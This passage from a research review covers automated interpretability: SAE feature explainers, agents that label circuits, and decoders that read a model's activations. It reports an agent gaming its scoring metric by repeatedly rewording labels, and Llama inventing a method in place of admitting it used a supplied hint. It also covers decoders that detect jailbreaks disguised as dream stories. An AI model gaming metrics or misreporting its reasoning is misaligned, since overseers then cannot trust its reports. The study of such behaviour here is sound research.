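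With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the total, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels and 80% of its final prediction score on held-out features. With the same amount of data, the Qwen explainer reached only 35% and 24% of its final scores, respectively.

The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained copy's best attempts already scored 53% as high as the fully trained explainer. Still, with 0.8% of the labels, the explainer did almost as well as the nearest-neighbour method did with all of them.

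OpenFold showed a similar result for proteins. Trained on 1,000 protein chains, also about 0.8% of the full set, it reached 77% of the score it got with all of them. The reasons are probably different. OpenFold started with random weights and relied on related sequences. An explainer starts as a language model that can already write descriptions and, if it is a copy of the target, already uses the directions it has to describe.

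Pepper and colleagues' experiments suggest how little such a model needs to learn. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which alters a feature's direction before it enters the model. Their simplest useful adapter computes

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $h$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this adapter has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. The list $b$, which is the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the loss.

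When the team gave the adapter a direction of all zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. An adapter trained on labels in capital letters produced descriptions that were in capitals but still accurate. The labels seem to have taught the model mainly what kind of answer to give, while the content came from the direction and the model's existing knowledge.

A much larger adapter, with 16.8 million weights, mostly memorised the training labels. It fitted them far more closely but did barely better than the simplest adapter on new features.

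Needing few labels matters less if labels are cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 in fees for Llama 3.1 or $8,500 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 price, labelling 0.8% of Li and colleagues' features would cost about $28, and labelling all 4 million about $3,500. These figures leave out the computation needed to find the passages that activate each feature. Needing few labels would save much more if producing them took human experts or long experiments.

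### When the explainer beats its labels

On held-out features, the trained Llama explainer's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels did (0.451 against 0.433). The difference is small, and the test may favour the explainer. Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia labels to train the model that makes the predictions, so that model may do best with typically worded descriptions, which a trained explainer tends to write.

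Pepper and colleagues found a larger gap with a different test. They had a language model write texts to fit a description, then checked whether those texts activated the feature. For Llama 3.3 70B, texts based on the training labels did so 50% of the time, and texts based on an adapter's descriptions did so 70% of the time. Part of this gap came from giving the adapter six attempts at each feature. When the researchers added five paraphrases of each label to choose from, the labels reached 60%. The adapters also did better than the labels in detection scoring on this model, but on Llama 3.1 8B the best adapter only matched the labels.

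Some training labels describe their features badly. One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and texts based on that label activated it 2% of the time. The adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and texts based on that description activated it every time. Such extreme cases are uncommon. Of 3,243 Llama Scope features, there were 87 for which every version of the label failed completely and one of the adapter's descriptions worked perfectly.

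Li and colleagues examined 100 of their explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible score for matching the label. They traced the low scores to these causes:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong or vague Neuronpedia label | 43.5% |
| Ordinary mistake by the explainer | about 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the model that judged the match | 11% |

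In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its Neuronpedia label described technical computing terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. The explainer's share of the failures is higher than 27% including the rarely active features, which it also got wrong. Even so, the labels caused about as many of the failures as the explainer did.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more examples of faulty labels. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. It described another as third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit these labels activated neither feature.

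An explainer model can learn the right labels even when some of its training labels are wrong. Suppose that ten features with similar directions all respond to event-handling code. The labeller describes seven of them correctly and gives each of the other three a different wrong label. The directions don't show which labels are wrong, so the explainer does best by giving all ten features the most common label. That label is correct for all ten, including the three that were mislabelled in the training data. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements, where the line can be closer to the truth than the individual points.

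This works only when the labeller's mistakes vary. If the labeller had called all ten features "computer code", the explainer would have learned to do the same. Labelling models make some mistakes consistently, such as describing a feature too broadly, and more labels from the same model would not correct them.

The example also shows why agreement with the labels is a poor final test. An explainer that described all ten features correctly would score only 70%, because three of the labels are wrong, while one that repeated those three mistakes and got the other seven right would score 100%. As explainers improve, more of their disagreements with the catalogue will be corrections, and a score based on agreement will count these as errors.

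Researchers could use NMR data, which come from a separate kind of experiment, to show when AlphaFold's predictions were better than crystal structures. The nearest equivalent for a feature is its record of activations, but comparing this record with a description takes another language model, which can also make mistakes.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove bad labels before training. They had a language model rate how specific each Neuronpedia label was, whether the passages that activated the feature had a clear pattern, and whether those passages supported the label, and they trained only on features that passed. This probably removed many vague labels, but a rating model prone to the same mistakes as the labeller would miss some of them. Meng and colleagues say that agreement with the filtered labels still does not establish that a description is correct.

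### A new dictionary for the same model

SAEs do not find the same features every time, so an explainer that worked only on the dictionary it had learned from would be of limited use. Meng and colleagues tested whether an explainer would work on a different dictionary, using Gemma 3 27B. They trained it on 48,000 labelled features from a dictionary of 262,000 at layer 16, then applied it to a separate dictionary of 65,000 features for the same layer.

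On 1,000 new features from the original dictionary, the explainer agreed with the filtered labels 56% of the time. On the other dictionary, it agreed 66% of the time without further training. This test partly overlaps with the training data, since two dictionaries for one layer usually share some features. Agreement also fell from 80.5% to 56.5% on the features at the start of each dictionary, which contribute most to reconstructing the activations. Even so, the explainer clearly did not depend on one particular list of features.

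Pepper and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B. An adapter trained on labels from Goodfire's dictionary produced working descriptions of Llama Scope features 47.6% of the time, slightly more often than adapters trained on Llama Scope's own labels. They suggest that Goodfire's labels may be better, but the adapters trained on Llama Scope's labels scored higher on detection.

These results support the idea that an unstable feature can still be a useful training example.

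Even within one model, results differ between layers. Using 12,000 labels for each layer, Meng and colleagues got 49% agreement at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B but only 20% at layer 53. A direction inserted at a late layer passes through fewer layers before the model has to describe it, which may explain the drop. The dictionaries for the two layers also differ, so some of the drop may come from the features themselves.

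Explainers trained on SAE features also did poorly on other kinds of direction. Pepper and colleagues made directions for 49,637 Wikipedia topics by asking the model to "Tell me about" each topic and subtracting the average activation. An adapter trained on these directions identified the right topic for 79% of new directions. Adapters of the same type trained on SAE labels did so for less than 9%, compared with about 1% for an untrained model.

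The adapter trained on topics helped with a harder task, identifying a reasoning step that the model leaves unstated. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", it may have represented Plato internally without mentioning him. The researchers took activations from every layer and token of 500 such questions and generated ten descriptions of each activation. At least one description named the unstated link for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without the adapter. This test is lenient because each question had so many descriptions. Where both methods found the link, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions mentioned it. Adapters trained on SAE labels did worse than the one trained on topics, but still better than no adapter.

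### Moving an explainer to another model

In Li and colleagues' table, Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen3 8B described them, and better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did without alignment. The gap was widest on raw activations, where Qwen scored 0.211 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.126. Copying the label of the nearest training feature would have scored higher than either, at 0.389. Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B had learned from the same labels as Llama 3.1 8B, but what they learned did not extend far beyond SAE features.

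Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to "privileged access", the idea that a model can explain its own computations better than other models can. A simpler explanation is that different models use different coordinates. Llama 3 8B is a separate model, but its activations are very similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, and it described the features equally well. Qwen's activations had almost no similarity to the target's, so Qwen had to learn to translate between them while learning to describe features.

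To test the effect of coordinates, the team ran both models on ordinary text before training the 70B model on labels, and learned a translation that brought the target's activations as close as possible to the explainer's. This alignment closed the entire gap with Llama 3.1 8B in predicting the activations of SAE features. On raw activations, it raised the 70B model's score from 0.126 to 0.338, which closed 57% of the gap. On differences between activations, it closed 42%.

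Much of the apparent advantage of self-explanation therefore came from not needing a translation. The rest might come from real privileged access or from information lost in a simple linear translation. Li and colleagues did not align Qwen this way, so its low scores are weak evidence that a model from another family cannot explain the features.

A similar pattern appeared with Gemma 2 9B as the target. An explainer based on the same model scored 0.43 at matching the labels, compared with 0.34 for one based on Llama and 0.32 for the nearest-neighbour method. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored highest, at 0.57, so skill at following instructions can matter more than the closest possible match between explainer and target.

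All of these explainers learned from labels for the target model's own features. Meng and colleagues tried the harder task of describing features from models whose labels the explainer had not been trained on. They connected their explainer for Gemma 3 27B to the 1B and 4B models through a translation learned from unlabelled text. The table shows how often the descriptions agreed with the filtered labels.

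| Target model | Explainer trained on the target's own labels | Explainer for the 27B model, with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4% | 32.1% |

For the 1B model, the borrowed explainer did slightly better than one trained specially for it, probably because the 27B model is much more capable. For the 4B model, the borrowed explainer kept about four-fifths of the performance. This is the most direct evidence that labels from one model can help explain another. However, the three models belong to the same family and tokenize text the same way, and most of the descriptions still disagreed with the labels.

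Explainers have also worked across model families, but the main examples did not learn from feature labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to answer questions about a text using only another model's activations. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, its answers scored 0.369 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 0.379 when Llama decoded its own activations. The score was 0.346 when the paper reused a version of Qwen trained to read Qwen's own activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama. Methods without training had negative scores. A larger Qwen model trained to decode Llama's activations scored 0.388, so a capable explainer from another family can sometimes decode a model's activations as well as the model itself.

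Kim and colleagues passed activations from five models through their common space to an explainer built for Qwen2.5 7B. They then trained a classifier to identify which of nine kinds of text had produced an activation, using the explainer's descriptions. The classifier was right 95% of the time for Qwen2.5's own activations and 85% of the time for those of OLMo 2, the last model added to the space, compared with 11% for guessing. But identifying the general kind of text is much easier than describing one feature accurately. The team had also already excluded models whose activations did not translate well.

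A feature dictionary can therefore train a labeller for the model it came from, and that labeller can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. The evidence that labellers can work on a new model is limited to closely related models and to explainers trained in other ways. Each successful transfer also needed a translation fitted to the new model's activations. AlphaFold needs no such preparation for a new protein, because all proteins use the same twenty or so amino acids. A feature explainer also needs a direction to describe, so someone must still train an SAE on the new model or find its directions another way.

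## Can labelled circuits train or test an interpretability agent?

An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments and decides when to stop, whereas a feature explainer produces its label in one step. Circuits need this kind of investigation more than single features do, because explaining a circuit includes explaining how its components work together.

Developers could train an interpretability agent on labelled circuits, adjusting its weights until its explanations match the labels. They could also test the agent by hiding the labels and counting how many it gets right. Or they could put a few labelled circuits in its instructions as worked examples, which leaves its weights unchanged. Nearly all the published work uses labelled circuits for testing.

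### One cycle of an agent's work

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that other researchers had already located. The agent starts with 20 example sentences and has three main tools. One shows which tokens an attention head attends to. Another, the logit lens, shows which next tokens a component's output makes more likely. The third performs activation patching.

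In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which takes part in the "Mary and John" task. In the first results, the head attended mostly from the final "to" to the recipient's name, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 out of 1 in three of the sentences. The logit lens showed that the head's output strongly favoured that name.

The agent then listed five hypotheses. For example, the head might pick out the recipient after a verb of giving, find whichever person isn't acting regardless of the verb, or just attend to names in certain positions. To tell these apart, the agent wrote new sentences. One of them, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", has no verb of giving. Others swapped the order of the names or added a third person. The agent also patched in the head's activation from a different sentence.

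After further cycles, the agent concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name. This description held for several verbs but not for companies or other non-human characters. Disabling the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The published label for this head is "name mover", meaning it copies the right name to the output, so the two accounts largely agree. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

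### Agreement with published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on circuits from six published analyses:

| Task | Network | Components | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" sentences | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| "Mary and John" sentences | Pythia 160M | 14 | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
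| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA 7B | 64 | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions. For each one, it picked the published role that fitted best, and the description counted as correct if the original researchers had assigned that role to the component. The team also checked whether the agent grouped the components as the researchers had.

For comparison, the team gave the same Claude model the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it answer in a single pass. The agent averaged 14 tool calls and 4.5 cycles per component. Both agreed with the published descriptions fairly often but not consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the single pass.

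The extra experiments could not raise the score, so this result doesn't show that they were useless. The agent's finding that the name-moving head ignores companies is new information about the head, but it cannot improve the match with a label based on sentences about people.

### Doubtful labels and memorised answers

Some of the disagreements came from the published labels. One head in Pythia 160M had the label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

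The largest group in the LLaMA circuit, 40 "value fetcher" heads, has the same problem. These heads supposedly attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, one of them attended most strongly to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time. A third attended most strongly to a wrong object from the text 66% of the time, so one label can hardly be right for all of them. The original analysis also lists one head under three of its four roles, so a test that accepts only one answer per head will sometimes mark a correct answer wrong.

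A more basic problem is that the agent may already know the answers. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the "Mary and John" circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the roles and most of the heads that perform them. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with some mistakes. The team could easily have missed Claude's prior knowledge, because Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example sentence.

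To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team corrupted the results of its experiments. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled}$$

Suppose a head's attention to three names is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and shuffling gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the agent receives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, it receives 0.24, 0.66 and 0.1, so the wrong name gets the most attention.

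On the "Mary and John" task, the accuracy of both the agent and the single pass changed little at low noise levels and fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. The models were therefore using the evidence and not only reciting the paper. But memory may still have helped, because the misleading results that heavy noise produces would also hurt a model that combined the evidence with what it remembered. The steady accuracy at lower noise could come from memory or from interpreting the noisy evidence correctly.

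### A check without published labels

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the network predicts. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from there (OV). The team swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

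$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

Here JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the network's predictions for the next token. It is 0 if nothing changes.

A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

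For each head, $a$ is the average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If someone puts the head in the wrong group and the two values swap, the score is −0.75. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits. The sixth, the year task, has no score because all its attention heads have the same role.

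| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones every time, which is good independent evidence that the original researchers found real structure. The models' groups scored between the two. In four of the five circuits, runs that scored higher on this check also tended to agree more with the published groups. In the fifth, from Pythia, the two measures were almost unrelated.

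Haklay and colleagues present the check as a proof of concept. It applies only to attention heads, and even the published groups score modestly. It also tests only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

### Circuits with known roles

Networks built from programs avoid both disputed and memorised answers. Khan and colleagues used 84 of them, taken from InterpBench, to make a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 components back to the line of the program it carries out, then gave it a short description and one of five role tags:

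| Role | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier results | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The agent, HyVE, receives five examples of a network's inputs and outputs and a list of the components in the circuit. For each component, it gathers observations, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, for at most three attempts in all. HyVE was run with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted.

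| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role-tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, MLP blocks are always mappers, combiners or indicators, and attention heads are always aggregators or routers. An agent that called every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 64% right without running any experiments. The role descriptions are a better measure, and the best model earned only 59% of the available marks on them.

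An agent can also guess the whole task from the five examples. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same model but had no set procedure. Both described the task correctly 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

The agents mostly failed at testing their ideas. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2 for soundness against Claude's 1.24, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Typical errors were giving tables of numbers the wrong shape and misusing software tools.

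Even tests that ran could be too weak to catch a wrong description. In the network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, one attention head averages equally over all earlier positions, but Claude described it as attending mainly to the x's. Claude planned to test this by disabling the head and checking whether the output changed. A change would show that the head matters, but not where it attends.

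Testing improved Khan and colleagues' results. When they removed the testing stage, the share of correctly described tasks fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude and 3 for GPT-5.4. Haklay and colleagues found no such benefit from repeated experiments, possibly because their models could recall or guess many of the answers.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model, uses to add three numbers. The paper describing this circuit came out after the agents' training data reportedly ended, so the agents were unlikely to have memorised it. The paper did not give a role for every component, so the team ran its own experiments to work out roles for ten of them. It deliberately kept four that look important but have little effect.

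One head attended mostly to the third number. Claude first proposed that it was one of the main heads carrying that number to the end of the calculation. Disabling the head did not reduce the model's accuracy, so Claude rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. Disabling it along with two other heads reduced accuracy more than disabling those two alone, which supported the revised hypothesis.

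Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one correct and seven wrong, because it often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Yet Gemini had written the best descriptions of the manufactured circuits. This is only one circuit, but the result is a reason not to choose an agent by its score on manufactured networks.

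### Agents that label single features

Features are simpler to explain than circuits, but it is unclear how much agents improve their labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise one-pass labels for features of Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they ranked the original label and its revisions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

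They present this as a consistent improvement, but they compared each original label with four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are about that level, and GPT-4o mini did worse. Some individual revisions were clearly better. For example, one original label described expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

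Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software, and with human experts. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and found that 19 failed at least one of their criteria for a good explanation. They then built an agent from Claude Haiku 4.5 to fix these failures. On 27 features, Delphi scored 83.8% on average, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%.

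The experts' low score probably reflects the scoring method more than the quality of their labels. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% in a detection test, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels covered the weaker activations too, which made them more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply.

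The agent adapted to the scoring. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times without further research, for a gain of about 2%. It also rarely used its tool for changing a feature and watching the output, because doing so did not improve its score. About 15% of the features were better explained by their effect on the output, and the automated methods got these wrong. An agent trained to maximise the same score would have even more reason to ignore such effects.

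### Stronger models and worked demonstrations

Several of these models were already dated by late 2026. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on searching a dictionary of 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The overall score combined how prominent the feature is when the concept appears, how well it separates the concept from similar ones, and how much amplifying it makes the model write about the concept.

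Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored highest of the agents with 65.8, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 65.4. Features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The best agents nearly matched the experts at separating concepts (92.9 against 98.9), but the features they chose had much less effect on what the model wrote (31.5 against 57.8). Tan and colleagues found that the agents often designed good comparisons and then misread the results.

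There appear to be no published results for circuit labelling with models this recent. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues cites only Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues on moving from explaining features to explaining circuits. Newer models would probably do better, because GPT-6.1 Sol did well on WeightBench's reading tasks and a model that writes reliable code would avoid many of HyVE's failures.

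Worked demonstrations have produced the largest reported improvement. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to build an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to cats but promote words like "cute". The agent saved each revision that fixed a faulty explanation as an example, and condensed recurring patterns into general advice. With these examples and advice, the share of new features for which all three descriptions passed their tests rose from 58% to 92%. The advice also helped with features from a different model.

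These demonstrations came from the agent's own work, not a published catalogue. They show that a modest number of worked cases can help an agent without changing its weights. But the agent saved revisions that passed its tests, and the 92% comes from the same tests, so the agent may partly have learned how to pass them. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a second judge, agreed with 80% to 87% of the pass decisions it checked. Nobody seems to have tried this with labelled circuits.

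### Training an agent on circuits

No published work appears to have trained an interpretability agent on labelled circuits. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model on compiled networks, but it converts weights directly into a program without running experiments.

The closest attempt is Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, which trained a small neural network, not a language model, to find circuits in GPT-2 small. For each task, it starts with the 3,000 connections that a faster method ranks as most important, out of about 32,000, and removes them in batches. It earns a reward for making the circuit smaller while keeping it faithful, which Khadka measures as

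$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}}$$

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the same measure with every connection removed. If KL is 0.3 and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

Khadka trained the system on four variants each of three tasks, then applied it to seven new tasks without further training. Other researchers had already named 44 important components for six of these new tasks, and the system's circuits contained 42 of them. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections in a model with 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. ACDC, which starts a new search for every task, found smaller circuits for nine of the ten tasks compared.

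Khadka's results suggest that skill at finding circuits can carry over from one task to another, at least within one small model. But the published circuits served only to check the system's answers. Its reward came from interventions on GPT-2, and it does not describe what any component does.

Developers could use manufactured circuits to train an agent to describe components. Khan and colleagues wrote their labels by hand, but the labels follow from the programs, so software could probably produce many more. However, the agent might then do badly on ordinary networks, as Gemini did on the arithmetic circuit.

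### How many labelled circuits are there?

The six published analyses and AgenticInterpBench together contain 90 circuits and 306 role labels. The PDB held about 140,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, more than 1,500 times the number of circuits. The smallest sample used to train OpenFold had 1,000 protein chains, 11 times the number of circuits. Other labelled circuits exist, including ones that Khadka cites for gendered pronouns, syllogisms and multiple-choice questions, but a few dozen more would hardly change the comparison.

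These numbers make the gap look smaller than it is. Of the 90 circuits, 84 come from manufactured networks and average about two components each. The six from ordinary models have 143 labels, but these overlap. The three circuits in GPT-2 small list 34 attention heads, only 27 of them distinct. For example, the head that moves names in the "Mary and John" task also moves letters in the acronym task.

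Disputed and memorised labels reduce the usable number further. The 40 doubtful "value fetchers" and the two "Mary and John" circuits, whose roles Claude could recite, account for 72 of the 143 labels. With a disputed label, an agent may learn the wrong role or be penalised for finding the right one. A memorised circuit can't test an agent and adds little to training, because the model has already learned it.

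Memorisation is a much smaller problem for proteins, because researchers can test a system on structures newer than its training data. A comparable test for agents needs circuits that researchers worked out in ordinary models after the agent's training data ended. Khan and colleagues had one such circuit, with ten components.

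## Can an interpreter be trained without a catalogue?

Feature labels and labelled circuits are explanations that a person or a language model had to write, but training examples can also come from the network's own behaviour. Anyone with the network's weights can run it on a new sentence and record the output, or replace one activation and record how the output changes. Developers can therefore produce as many of these examples as they like, whereas each new protein structure needed laboratory work.

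Training an interpreter on a network's outputs has one disadvantage compared with training a protein model on laboratory structures. Biologists want to predict the structures themselves, but nobody needs an interpreter to predict outputs, because running the network is easier. Researchers hope that an interpreter trained to predict outputs will have to learn something about the network's internals, which it can then explain to people.

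### Steinhardt's plan

Jacob Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes how this could work. Developers would choose a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. Such tasks include predicting the results of interventions and finding the neurons that switch a behaviour on or off. Developers would train the assistant on a very large amount of data and make what it learns available to people, either by forcing its information through a narrow channel that people can read or by rewarding it for helpful explanations.

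Steinhardt thinks this combines the strengths of ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Training pushes the assistant to understand the whole network, while people can ask it practical questions and often check the answers. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition, and he thinks an assistant could use something more structured, such as logical formulas. If he is right, it matters less that dictionaries change between training runs. But the plan depends on the choice of task, because an assistant that can succeed in some other way doesn't need to learn about the network's internals.

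### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It works in three steps:

1. For each token, an encoder compares Llama's activation at layer 15 with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores.
2. A table of learned weights turns these scores into a list of numbers that a language model can take as input.
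3. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, receives these numbers and a question in words, and writes an answer.

The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions. The decoder gets all its information about the original activations from those concepts.

The team first trained both parts on web text, which it cut into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. Llama processed the prefix and the middle. The encoder compressed the activations from the middle, and the decoder had to predict the suffix. Training minimised

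$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\, E(a)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the suffix and $E(a)$ is the encoder's output. If the suffix had only two tokens and the decoder gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

The right answers in the first stage came from the web text, not from Llama. The assistant therefore learns to predict the coming text from Llama's activations, which is not quite the same as predicting what Llama will do. Training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions instead gave similar but slightly worse results.

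In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They used only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions consistently revealed the same assumption. They trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. After 36 million tokens of first-stage training, it did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier kind of decoder that receives the full activations. A version with an ordinary SAE as its encoder did poorly.

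The team then tried three kinds of unusual behaviour:

- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On another disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled its success, so the concepts had left out important information.
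- **Secret hints.** Llama was asked for very large primes, with the answer supplied as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked later whether it had used a shortcut, it usually invented a clever method. Decoders that received the full activations were much better at revealing the hint.
- **Implanted concepts.** The team added a direction for a concept such as oceans to Llama's activations. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself. But an ordinary SAE had more features whose labels fitted the implanted concept.

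More training data generally made the concepts easier to interpret, but they improved little after about 100 million tokens. By then, SAEs with 50 active features were already more interpretable.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, removed the narrow channel altogether. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the target's activations. Each question contains placeholder tokens, and the target's activations enter at those positions:

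$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the formula, $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation the oracle has to explain. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, then adds it to $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), then $v$ is rescaled to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

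| Task | Example question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | What were the previous ten tokens? | The text itself |
| Classifying text | Is this sentiment positive? | Existing labelled datasets |
| Describing hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that has read the instructions |

None of the training tasks required a catalogue of features, although all except the text-prediction task, which had about 600,000 examples, needed labels. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took 10 hours on one high-end chip. The team also tried adding SAE feature descriptions to the training data, but the results were mixed and did not justify the extra complexity.

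In another experiment, the team kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced many of the labelled ones with text-prediction examples, which anyone can generate from raw text. The oracle improved on most measures, so the new examples were more useful than the labelled ones they replaced.

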